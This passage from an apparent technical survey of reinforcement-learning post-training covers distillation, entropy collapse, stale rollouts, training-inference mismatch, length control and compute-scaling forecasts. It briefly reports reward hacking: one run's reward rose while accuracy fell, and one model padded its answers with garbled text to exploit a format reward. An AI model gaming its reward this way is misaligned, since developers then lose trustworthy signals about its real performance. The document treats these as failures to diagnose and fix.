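| Second RL stage | 93.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Second RL stage, double window | 94.1 | 93.2 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| Third RL stage, high effort, double window | 93.2 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 |
| Third RL stage, medium effort | 90.9 | 90.8 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| Third RL stage, low effort | 82.3 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

Self-distillation made the reasoning shorter and the answers more accurate. R1's AIME score also rose when DeepSeek restarted from the base model with selected responses. Both projects left the model's failures out of the training examples, so the new copy learned from better responses than the old one typically produced. The second reinforcement-learning stage then brought its largest gains on the two harder benchmarks.

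The third stage made the model more flexible but slightly less accurate. With the double window, the high-effort setting scored one to three points below the second-stage model. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very long training examples and interference from the shorter settings. Medium effort looks like a good compromise, since it averaged about 8,100 tokens per response, compared with 20,800 for high effort, and lost less than a point on AIME 2026.

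Ring's first stage alone beat R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score by 11 points, but the two projects used different base models and Ring's researchers could draw on 18 months of published work. Comparing Ring's trillion-parameter model with its smaller one is a better test of scale. The smaller model, Ring-2.5-flash-Zero, has 104 billion parameters (7.4 billion active) and reached about 71% on AIME 2024 after 5,200 steps, while the trillion-parameter model reached 89% after 3,600.

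The larger model also organised its reasoning into numbered steps and checked its work without a reward for either, while the 104B model needed a special reward. This suggests that a stronger base model may need less help from the kind of human-edited examples DeepSeek used to make R1 readable. However, the base model may have learned the style in pretraining, since R1-style reasoning was widely available online by 2026.

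The pipeline used no human-written reasoning, but it relied on an outside model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, as the judge when problems became too hard for rule-based checking. The resulting model did not match the best models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.3% on AIME 2026, 96.7% on HMMT and 91.4% on IMOAnswerBench, which is about five points higher on AIME and 16 points higher on each of the other two.

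### Distil a small model or train it by reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models on R1's 800,000 SFT examples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained Qwen2.5-32B by zero RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. The table shows pass@1 for that model and five of the distilled ones.

| Starting model and method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
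|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Distillation beat zero RL on every benchmark for the 32B model. It also took less work, since zero RL needed about five million rollouts, while distillation used 800,000 ready-made examples two or three times each. Better reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap, at least at this scale, because DAPO's improvements brought the same base model to only 50% on AIME.

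The contrast is even greater for Llama-3.1-8B. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, zero RL left its AIME score at 0.2%, though their training run was much smaller than DeepSeek's. With distillation, the model scored 50.4%. In distillation, the student trains on every token of a complete solution, so it doesn't have to find a correct answer first.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. The examples came from R1, a much larger model that DeepSeek had already trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation is cheap for later developers, but only after someone has trained the first strong model.

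Whether a model counts as "small" also depends on the best available teacher. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their 104B model on responses from the trillion-parameter model's first stage, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, 15 points more than after its own zero RL. The teacher scored 89.1%.

The quality of the examples can matter more than their number. Qwen2.5-32B reached 78.4% after training on 100,000 of Ring's responses, about six points more than with DeepSeek's 800,000. Ring's teacher was stronger at mathematics and DeepSeek's examples covered many other subjects, so the result doesn't confirm the suggestion by Ring's developers that its style of reasoning is easier to learn.

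It makes sense to distil a small model first, then use reinforcement learning if it needs to improve further. DeepSeek left out reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of distillation, but expected it to help substantially. Starting with reinforcement learning makes more sense when no available teacher is good at the task, or when the teacher's terms of use forbid training on its outputs. It is also the only option for a developer whose model is already the best available.

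### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation trains the student to continue the teacher's text, but in use the student has to continue its own. An early mistake can leave it with text unlike anything in its training examples, which leads to more mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the responses and the teacher score them. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward for each token is positive if the teacher gives that token a higher probability than the student did, and negative if it gives a lower one.

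In the simplest version, which *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on, the advantage of token $o_t$ is

$$A_t=\ln\pi_T(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})-\ln\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, this is the KL divergence between the two models with a minus sign, so raising it moves the student towards the teacher.

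Suppose the student is working out 17 × 24 and writes "17 × 4 = 58". If the student gives "58" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.003, the advantage is ln(0.003/0.30), or about −4.6. The student then adds 340 and 58 correctly to get 398. If it gives "398" a probability of 0.97 and the teacher, given the same line, assigns 0.98, the advantage is +0.01. The penalty falls on the multiplication, where the mistake is, whereas GRPO would penalise both tokens equally. The teacher would also penalise mistakes that cancel out, which GRPO rewards.

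This method needs no reference answers or verifier, so it also works for tasks that are hard to check. But it needs the teacher's probability for every token, which rules out a teacher that returns only text. The formula also assumes both models use the same vocabulary.

By 2026 developers were using on-policy distillation to combine several models into one. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with one teacher per subject, where each question goes to the relevant teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar pipeline. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists, each with SFT followed by GRPO on prompts and rewards from its own field. It also trained specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties. It then merged the specialists through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning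 stage it had used for its previous model.

Merging specialists this way may avoid some of the conflicts that occur when one run trains for several goals. For example, R1's last stage could use preference rewards only briefly, and Ring lost accuracy when it trained on three response lengths together.

At each position, DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, not just the chosen one. This gives a less noisy signal but takes much more computation and memory. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the engineering that makes it practical. For example, the system loads each teacher only when needed, and stores a compact internal result from which it can reconstruct the teacher's probabilities later. DeepSeek still has to train each specialist in a separate reinforcement-learning run with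 GRPO.

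## Keeping a long run stable and its answers a sensible length

A run can improve for hundreds of steps and then fall apart, and the reward curve may give no warning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a field guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The guide lists what to check first for each symptom:

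| What the curves show | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero | Whether rewards differ within a group, answer extraction, the format reward |
| Reward rises but test accuracy falls | Each part of the reward separately, and how the model behaves |
| Entropy collapses, then shoots up | Entropy, the spread of rewards, response length |
| Probability ratios spike in a mixture-of-experts model | The largest ratio, and how evenly tokens are spread over the experts |
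| Outputs change after someone speeds up the rollout software | Drift from the original software's probabilities, changes in the choice of experts |

A rising reward with falling accuracy suggests reward hacking. Verma addresses this by making secondary rewards depend on a correct answer. Most of the other failures come from the training process itself.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

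$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

Entropy is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. Training logs usually show the average over all tokens in the rollouts. When entropy collapses, this average drops towards zero early in the run and accuracy levels off. The rollouts in a group become so similar that they tend to earn the same reward, and when they do, the model learns nothing from that group.

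Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula to this pattern:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $R$ is the test score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. If $a$ were 20 and $b$ 70, the score would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The highest possible score is $b-a$, because the policy gains accuracy by losing entropy, and at zero it has none left to lose. Across eleven models, Cui and colleagues found that the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, accounted for a 73% fall in entropy and 76% of the eventual gain in score. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

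Entropy falls because most updates confirm what the policy already prefers. Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one concentrates the probability. Rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one spreads it out, but this happens less often. A small share of tokens causes most of the drop, so Cui and colleagues restrict only those. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a drift penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the page for their code in an open-source training library, gives these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

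| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

An older remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being uncertain. Cui and colleagues found it ineffective. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that adjusts the bonus to keep entropy above a set level, such as its level before training. Clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even when rewards are random. Clipping can therefore cause some of the drop in entropy without any learning.

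Verma needed five versions of a search agent to get entropy under control. In the first, entropy collapsed at step 30. In the second and third, it shot up instead. The fourth used a higher upper clipping limit, which was not enough by itself. With Clip-Cov in the fifth, entropy still swung up and down, but the swings got smaller.

Low entropy isn't always a failure, though. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies. Failed responses had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models, so part of the usual drop in entropy may come from the model making fewer errors. Each result comes from a single run, so the ranking of methods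 is uncertain, but the GTPO result shows that a collapse in entropy needn't destroy accuracy. Cui and colleagues' formula is better used to forecast an ordinary run than to set a target for entropy.

### Stale rollouts

If training waits for every rollout, most of the hardware sits idle while the longest ones finish. Many developers therefore generate rollouts on some GPUs while updating the policy on others. This asynchronous training is faster, but the rollouts come from an older version of the policy than the one being updated.

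Training on responses from a slightly outdated policy does no harm. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led by Meta, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested PipelineRL, which sends new parameters to the rollout GPUs after every update, even in the middle of a response. One response may therefore come from several versions of the policy. The training GPUs pause if they get too far ahead, and a maximum lead of eight updates worked best. PipelineRL reached about the same final accuracy as a method that makes several updates from each large batch, but used less compute.

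In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested a much staler setup, in which they trained Qwen3-0.6B on the Countdown number game for 40 steps without updating the copy that generated the rollouts. In a second setup, the copy was up to date but stored in a compressed 8-bit form, which made its probabilities slightly wrong. The model solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after training on rollouts from an up-to-date, uncompressed copy.

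| Correction | Stale copy (%) | Compressed copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 26.4 |
| Importance weighting | 20.9 | 43.2 |
| Score centering | 12.2 | 46.5 |
| Both | 32.0 | 46.0 |

Importance weighting multiplies each token's effect by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the copy. Score centering deals with a different problem. With fresh rollouts, the pushes on all possible tokens at a given point cancel out on average unless some tokens lead to better results than others. With rollouts from a different policy, they don't cancel, so score centering subtracts what is left over.

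Centering was enough for the compressed copy because its error stayed about the same size. Staleness feeds on itself: a biased update moves the policy further from the old copy, which makes the next update more biased. Importance weighting holds this back until a few tokens have most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how close that point is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

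Four tokens with equal weights have an effective sample size of four, but with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it drops to 1.2. On Qwen3-1.7B, importance weighting began to fail at step 11, just as the effective sample size fell below half the actual number of tokens. Li and colleagues therefore refresh the copy whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold. Even the best correction in the table left the stale run 14 points short, so refreshing the copy frequently can matter more than choosing the right correction.

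### When the two programs disagree

Rollouts can be slightly wrong even when they aren't stale. Developers usually generate them with software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and calculate updates with separate training software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Even with identical parameters and text, the two programs give slightly different probabilities, because computers round at each step and the programs add numbers in different orders. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258, but (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, because the format has no 257 and rounds it down to 256 each time.

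The differences multiply over a response. The table shows how far apart the two programs' probabilities for a 10,000-token response can end up.

| Difference per token | Always in the same direction | In random directions (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.1 times | 1.001 times |
| 0.01% | 2.7 times | 1.01 times |
| 0.1% | 22,000 times | 1.1 times |

Random errors largely cancel out, so the main dangers are consistent errors and the occasional token on which the programs disagree sharply. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters. The reward belongs to the whole response, but the usual update works token by token, which in effect adds up the small differences instead of multiplying them. If every token in a 10,000-token response is off by 0.01% in the same direction, adding gives 2 instead of 2.7. If every token is off by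 0.1%, adding gives 11 instead of 22,000.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures how much training suffers when the rollout program doesn't exactly match the training software. It compares vLLM with VeXact, a slower rollout program built to match exactly, by training the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B with each and changing nothing else. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while with VeXact it reached 0.753. In one GRPO run on a 1.7B model with vLLM, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero. The usual measure of how far the policy had moved looked normal throughout the first decline.

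Higher precision reduces the problem at its source. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the final layer, which produces the token scores, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The ceiling is the share of held-out problems that the model would solve with unlimited training, estimated from its progress so far. The gain is well above the margin of error, which three repeated runs put at about 0.02. But the benefit depends on the rest of the method. In Meta's finished recipe, going back to lower precision made little difference to an 8B model, though it hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model.

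*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that replacing BF16 with FP16 nearly removes the mismatch. Both formats have 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range.

The alternative is to correct the update. Tang and colleagues compared three approaches on their 104B model. The uncorrected run collapsed within about 800 steps. IcePop, which ignores tokens on which the programs disagree too much, delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. The third run stayed stable. It computed the probability ratio by dividing the training program's current probability by the one the rollout program recorded. A GRPO run in the VeXact experiments used the same ratio but still collapsed, with its reward falling to about 0.4. Tang and colleagues also used CISPO's capped weights and a drift penalty, which may explain why their run stayed stable. It collapsed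 without the penalty. The correction that came closest to VeXact limited the weight of individual tokens and discarded responses with a large total mismatch.

Researchers disagree about whether the numerical gap grows during training. Li and colleagues found it roughly constant, but over only 40 steps. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the gap changes during training and that lowering the learning rate, which makes updates smaller, keeps it down. Tang and colleagues also saw it grow over a long run, so a short test is not enough to show that a setup is safe.

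### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can change which experts process a token. If two experts are nearly tied, the rollout program may pick one and the training program the other, and their results then differ by far more than a rounding error. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two programs' choices in Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routers chose differently, and 94% of tokens went to different experts in at least one layer. The overall mismatch was 2.4 times that of an ordinary 8B model. In one of the paper's training setups, plain GRPO crashed at step 120.

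Their solution, routing replay, reuses stored expert choices. Alibaba also did this before GSPO, but here the choices come from the rollout program. This halved the mismatch, bringing it close to the ordinary model's level, and slowed training by 3.45%. The slowdown depends on the software, and *Relax* (2026) reports 32% in one system and 1.9% in another. It also reports that the reward changed in the same way with and without replay, so not every run needs it.

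Zheng and Lin's team points out that replay trains the model to work well with the recorded experts, but in use the model picks its own. The recorded choices also go out of date as the router changes, a problem that *PR2* (2026) tries to solve by predicting the changes. In tests that took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, the team found that a simple update with importance weighting was the most stable option when each batch was used for one update. With several updates per batch, they needed both clipping and replay.

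Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, improve the correction instead. The same disturbance inside the model has a much larger effect on unlikely tokens. One that changes the ratio by 58% for a token with a probability of 10% changes it by only 0.6% for a token at 99%. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore falls mostly on unlikely tokens, which training may need most. Their cap is

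$$1+\lambda(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the training program's probability for the token and $\lambda$ is a setting. If $\lambda$ is 1, the cap is 1.9 for the unlikely token and 1.01 for the likely one. This gave the best average mathematics score among the methods they tested on all three of their mixture-of-experts models.

### Answers that keep growing

Longer reasoning often helps, but length that keeps rising after the reward has levelled off is a warning sign. Causes include GRPO's length bias and the equal token weights in Ring's first stage. In Tang and colleagues' runs, answers kept getting longer even for questions the model already answered correctly on the first attempt.

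One version of Tang and colleagues' format reward checked only the markers around the reasoning, and the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. They fixed this by giving credit only to responses that stopped after the closing answer marker.

Runaway length can also end a run. In one of the Clip-Cov runs in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7B model's score on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share containing a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every rollout then failed, so there were few successes to reinforce and the model never recovered.

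A strict token limit saves compute but cuts off some sound reasoning. Tang and colleagues found that doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward. Khatri and colleagues found that a model trained with a limit of 32,000 tokens improved more slowly at first than one limited to 14,000, but eventually overtook it. The benefit may appear only in long training runs, which would explain the different results.

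DAPO's gradual penalty discourages the model from writing responses close to the length limit. Khatri and colleagues instead interrupt the model after about 12,000 tokens of reasoning by inserting "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now." The model then has about 2,000 tokens for its solution. This way, a slow but promising attempt can still earn a reward instead of being cut off and counted as a failure.

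### Training several levels of effort

No single length suits every question. Tang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the mathematics problems in their data need at most 4,000 tokens. So many models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6, let the user choose how much they reason. More effort doesn't always mean a longer chain of thought. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 Sol uses about as much effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

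Ring's last training stage, which gave each effort level its own prompt and token limit, shows what the extra tokens buy:

| Effort | Average tokens | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT February 2025 (%) | HMMT November 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 65.3 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 88.1 | 80.4 | 84.8 |
| High | 20,817 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 86.4 |

Going from low to medium effort adds about 5,700 tokens and raises the average of the three scores by 21 points, or 3.7 points per thousand tokens. Going from medium to high adds another 12,700 tokens and 3.5 points, or less than 0.3 points per thousand. High effort is worth the extra tokens mainly on hard problems. It raised the score on the February HMMT by almost six points but on the November one by less than two.

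Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same result. On AIME problems that Ring and four other models all solved, Ring used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. This comparison leaves out every problem that at least one model failed, so it doesn't show whether Ring's advantage is as large on the hardest ones.

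## How gains grow with compute, and how to forecast them

Developers can continue a stable run for as long as they are willing to pay for it. To decide when to stop, they need to estimate how much more compute would improve the model. They also need to know whether the method that works best in a short test will still work best in a long run. Khatri and colleagues published a way to make such forecasts in October 2025. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used for the whole R1 project.

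### The S-shaped law

They set aside 1,000 of their 53,000 mathematics problems and tested the policy on them every 100 steps, with 16 responses to each. They then fitted this formula to the pass rate, the average share of correct responses:

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, in GPU-hours, and $R_C$ is the pass rate at that point.
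- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steep the curve is around that midpoint.

When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening near the ceiling. A higher ceiling improves a run's final performance, while a higher $B$ or a lower $C_{\text{mid}}$ mostly reduces the compute needed to get close to the ceiling.

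The table gives the pass rate of a hypothetical run for two values of $B$, with $R_0 = 0.30$, $A = 0.61$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 5{,}000$ GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, B = 1 | Pass rate, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.362 | 0.318 |
| 5,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 20,000 | 0.548 | 0.592 |
| 100,000 | 0.595 | 0.609 |

With $B$ at 1, the first 5,000 hours raise the pass rate by 0.155, while the last 80,000 raise it by only 0.047. Doubling $B$ makes the run slower before the midpoint and faster after it, but both runs approach a pass rate of 0.61.

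Each fitted curve applies to one model trained on one set of problems with one method, so changing any of these requires a new fit. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't follow the S-shape well.

### What moves the ceiling and what only changes the speed

Khatri and colleagues started with a method close to GRPO on an 8B model and changed one part at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The two changes that raised the ceiling most were using 32-bit precision in the final layer and replacing DAPO's clipping with CISPO or GSPO. With DAPO, the ceiling rose as they loosened the upper clipping limit, then fell when they loosened it too far.

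Two changes to the data also raised the ceiling. The first left questions out of the averaging when all their rollouts earned the same reward, and the second stopped using a question once the policy had solved it in at least 90% of its attempts. The choice between dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's or by neither made little difference, so one of the two biases that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO seems to matter little here.

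The researchers combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, the versions all had nearly the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin of error, and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO's clipping, for example, lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77.

The two sets of results can both be right. Several of the changes make training more stable, so removing one may have little effect when the others are in place. The ceilings from the short runs are also less certain. ScaleRL's fitted curve has reached only about 70% of its total gain by 4,000 hours, so much of the rest has to be extrapolated.

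The paper is inconsistent about two of the choices. Its abstract says that question selection and the asynchronous training method mainly affect speed. But the experiments show a higher ceiling when the policy stops seeing easy questions, and an appendix lists asynchronous training as one of the few choices that shift the ceiling. In the main text, the benefit of PipelineRL, the asynchronous method, is mostly greater speed, which fits the reported numbers better.

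The clearest differences in the ceiling came from making the whole run bigger. The table gives the fitted values for ScaleRL and several variations.

| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model, batch of 768, limit of about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Limit of about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
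| 32 rollouts per question instead of 16, same batch size | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Runs with larger batches or longer responses have higher ceilings but take more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoints of their curves, so a short test would favour the option with the lower ceiling. If we assume that the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 both start from a pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves give 0.60 for the smaller batch and 0.53 for the larger one at 16,000 GPU-hours. The larger batch overtakes the smaller one only at about 38,000 GPU-hours.

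Another drawback of small batches was that the models' scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, even while their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training questions, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for other tests.

### How good was the 100,000-hour forecast?

For their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, using the batch size of 2,048. They fitted the curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, then extended it to compare with the rest of the run. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off at about 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 did not change the estimate.

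The power law that researchers usually fit to pretraining did much worse:

$$R_C=A-\frac{D}{C^B}$$

where $D$ is another fitted constant. Fitted to the same data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, it put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting at 5,000 hours brought the estimate down to 0.74. The power law found the right ceiling only when the fit was restricted to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, and nobody has late data when a forecast would be most useful.

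The S-shaped law successfully predicted a run twice as long as the data used to fit it, but this was easier than it sounds. With the published values, the curve had already covered 93% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and would cover 98% by 100,000, so the forecast mostly tested whether the curve would flatten where expected. A similar test on Scout, which used the first 16,000 hours to predict the run up to 45,000, was a little more demanding because the curve goes from 90% to 98% of its gain over that range.

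The forecast also assumes that training stays stable. Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its responses hit the length limit. With a batch size of 768, training usually broke down once 10% to 15% of responses were cut off. In the ScaleRL runs on the 8B model with that batch size, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. A developer relying on a forecast should track the share of responses cut off alongside the pass rate.

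### Straight lines and hidden ceilings

Many runs end long before they flatten. Over such a stretch, a simpler law often fits just as well:

$$R_C=R_{\text{ref}}+b\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in compute. The law is called log-linear because it is a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. It approximates the middle of the S-curve, where each doubling of compute adds roughly the same amount to the score.

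The table returns to the invented run with $B$ at 1 and draws a straight line through its first three points.

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 10,000 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 20,000 | 0.548 | 0.558 |
| 40,000 | 0.576 | 0.610 |
| 80,000 | 0.592 | 0.662 |

The two agree up to 10,000 hours and are still close at 20,000. By 80,000 hours, the straight line is well above the true ceiling of 0.61, because a straight line can't level off.

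Fitting the S-shaped law to early data doesn't solve the problem either. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is approximately

$$R_C-R_0\approx(A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

We can therefore estimate the ratio of $A-R_0$ to $C_{\text{mid}}^B$ from early data, but not the two values separately. Suppose another invented run also starts at 0.30 with $B$ at 1, but has a ceiling of 0.92 and a midpoint of 10,000 hours. Its total gain and midpoint are both twice those of the first run, so the ratio is the same. After 1,000 hours, the pass rates are 0.352 for the first run and 0.356 for the second, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. After 100,000 hours, they are 0.595 and 0.864.

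A log-linear fit is suitable for predicting a modest extension of a run, but a ceiling is worth quoting only once the curve has begun to flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the log-linear law and the law with a ceiling were often nearly indistinguishable within the fitted range. Forecasts to about twice the compute worked well for mathematics but less reliably for coding and planning.

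Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a proprietary model, reports log-linear gains on the training problems as the number of training steps increased, and smooth improvement on tasks outside the training set. But steps with longer responses use more compute, and response length changed during training. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests, such as AIME, the model's responses first grew, then became much shorter, then grew again. Gains that are log-linear in steps might therefore not be log-linear in GPU-hours.

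### Forecasting from pretraining, using chess

Both laws apply only once a reinforcement-learning run has started. It would be more useful to know beforehand how much a given base model will gain, and how to split a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Testing this directly would mean pretraining many language models and then training each one with reinforcement learning, which is very expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead, because small models can learn to play it reasonably well.

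The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, written as sequences of moves. The models then went through SFT on chess puzzles, learning to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. These continuations serve as a chain of thought made up only of chess moves. Finally, the models trained on puzzles with GRPO and received a reward only if every move in the solution was correct. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each taken from several points in pretraining, for 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

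They measured compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, so that they could compare the stages directly. Most of their runs stopped well short of the ceiling, and only the 20-million-parameter model had enough data for a reliable S-shaped fit. They therefore used a log-linear law and connected it to pretraining:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in games it hasn't seen. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives the expected score at a reference value of $C_{\text{RL}}$, $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$.

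Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as reinforcement-learning compute rose from $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs. A correlation of −1 would mean that sorting the models from lowest to highest loss also sorted them from highest to lowest score. Loss was less strongly correlated with scores just before reinforcement learning, so it reflected some potential that those scores did not.

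Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. The number of tokens mattered more than the number of parameters, although larger models improved slightly faster when trained on the same number of tokens. More pretraining therefore raises both the starting score and the gain from additional compute. In an invented example, one model scores 0.34 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs and gains 0.08 from each tenfold increase, while a model pretrained on fewer tokens scores 0.30 and gains 0.05. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs they score 0.50 and 0.40, so the gap has grown from 0.04 to 0.10.

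Pretraining has diminishing returns too, so the best way to divide compute between it and reinforcement learning depends on the total budget. On a small budget, pass@1 was highest when nearly all the compute went to pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak pretrained model. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% of total compute for the 20-million-parameter model.

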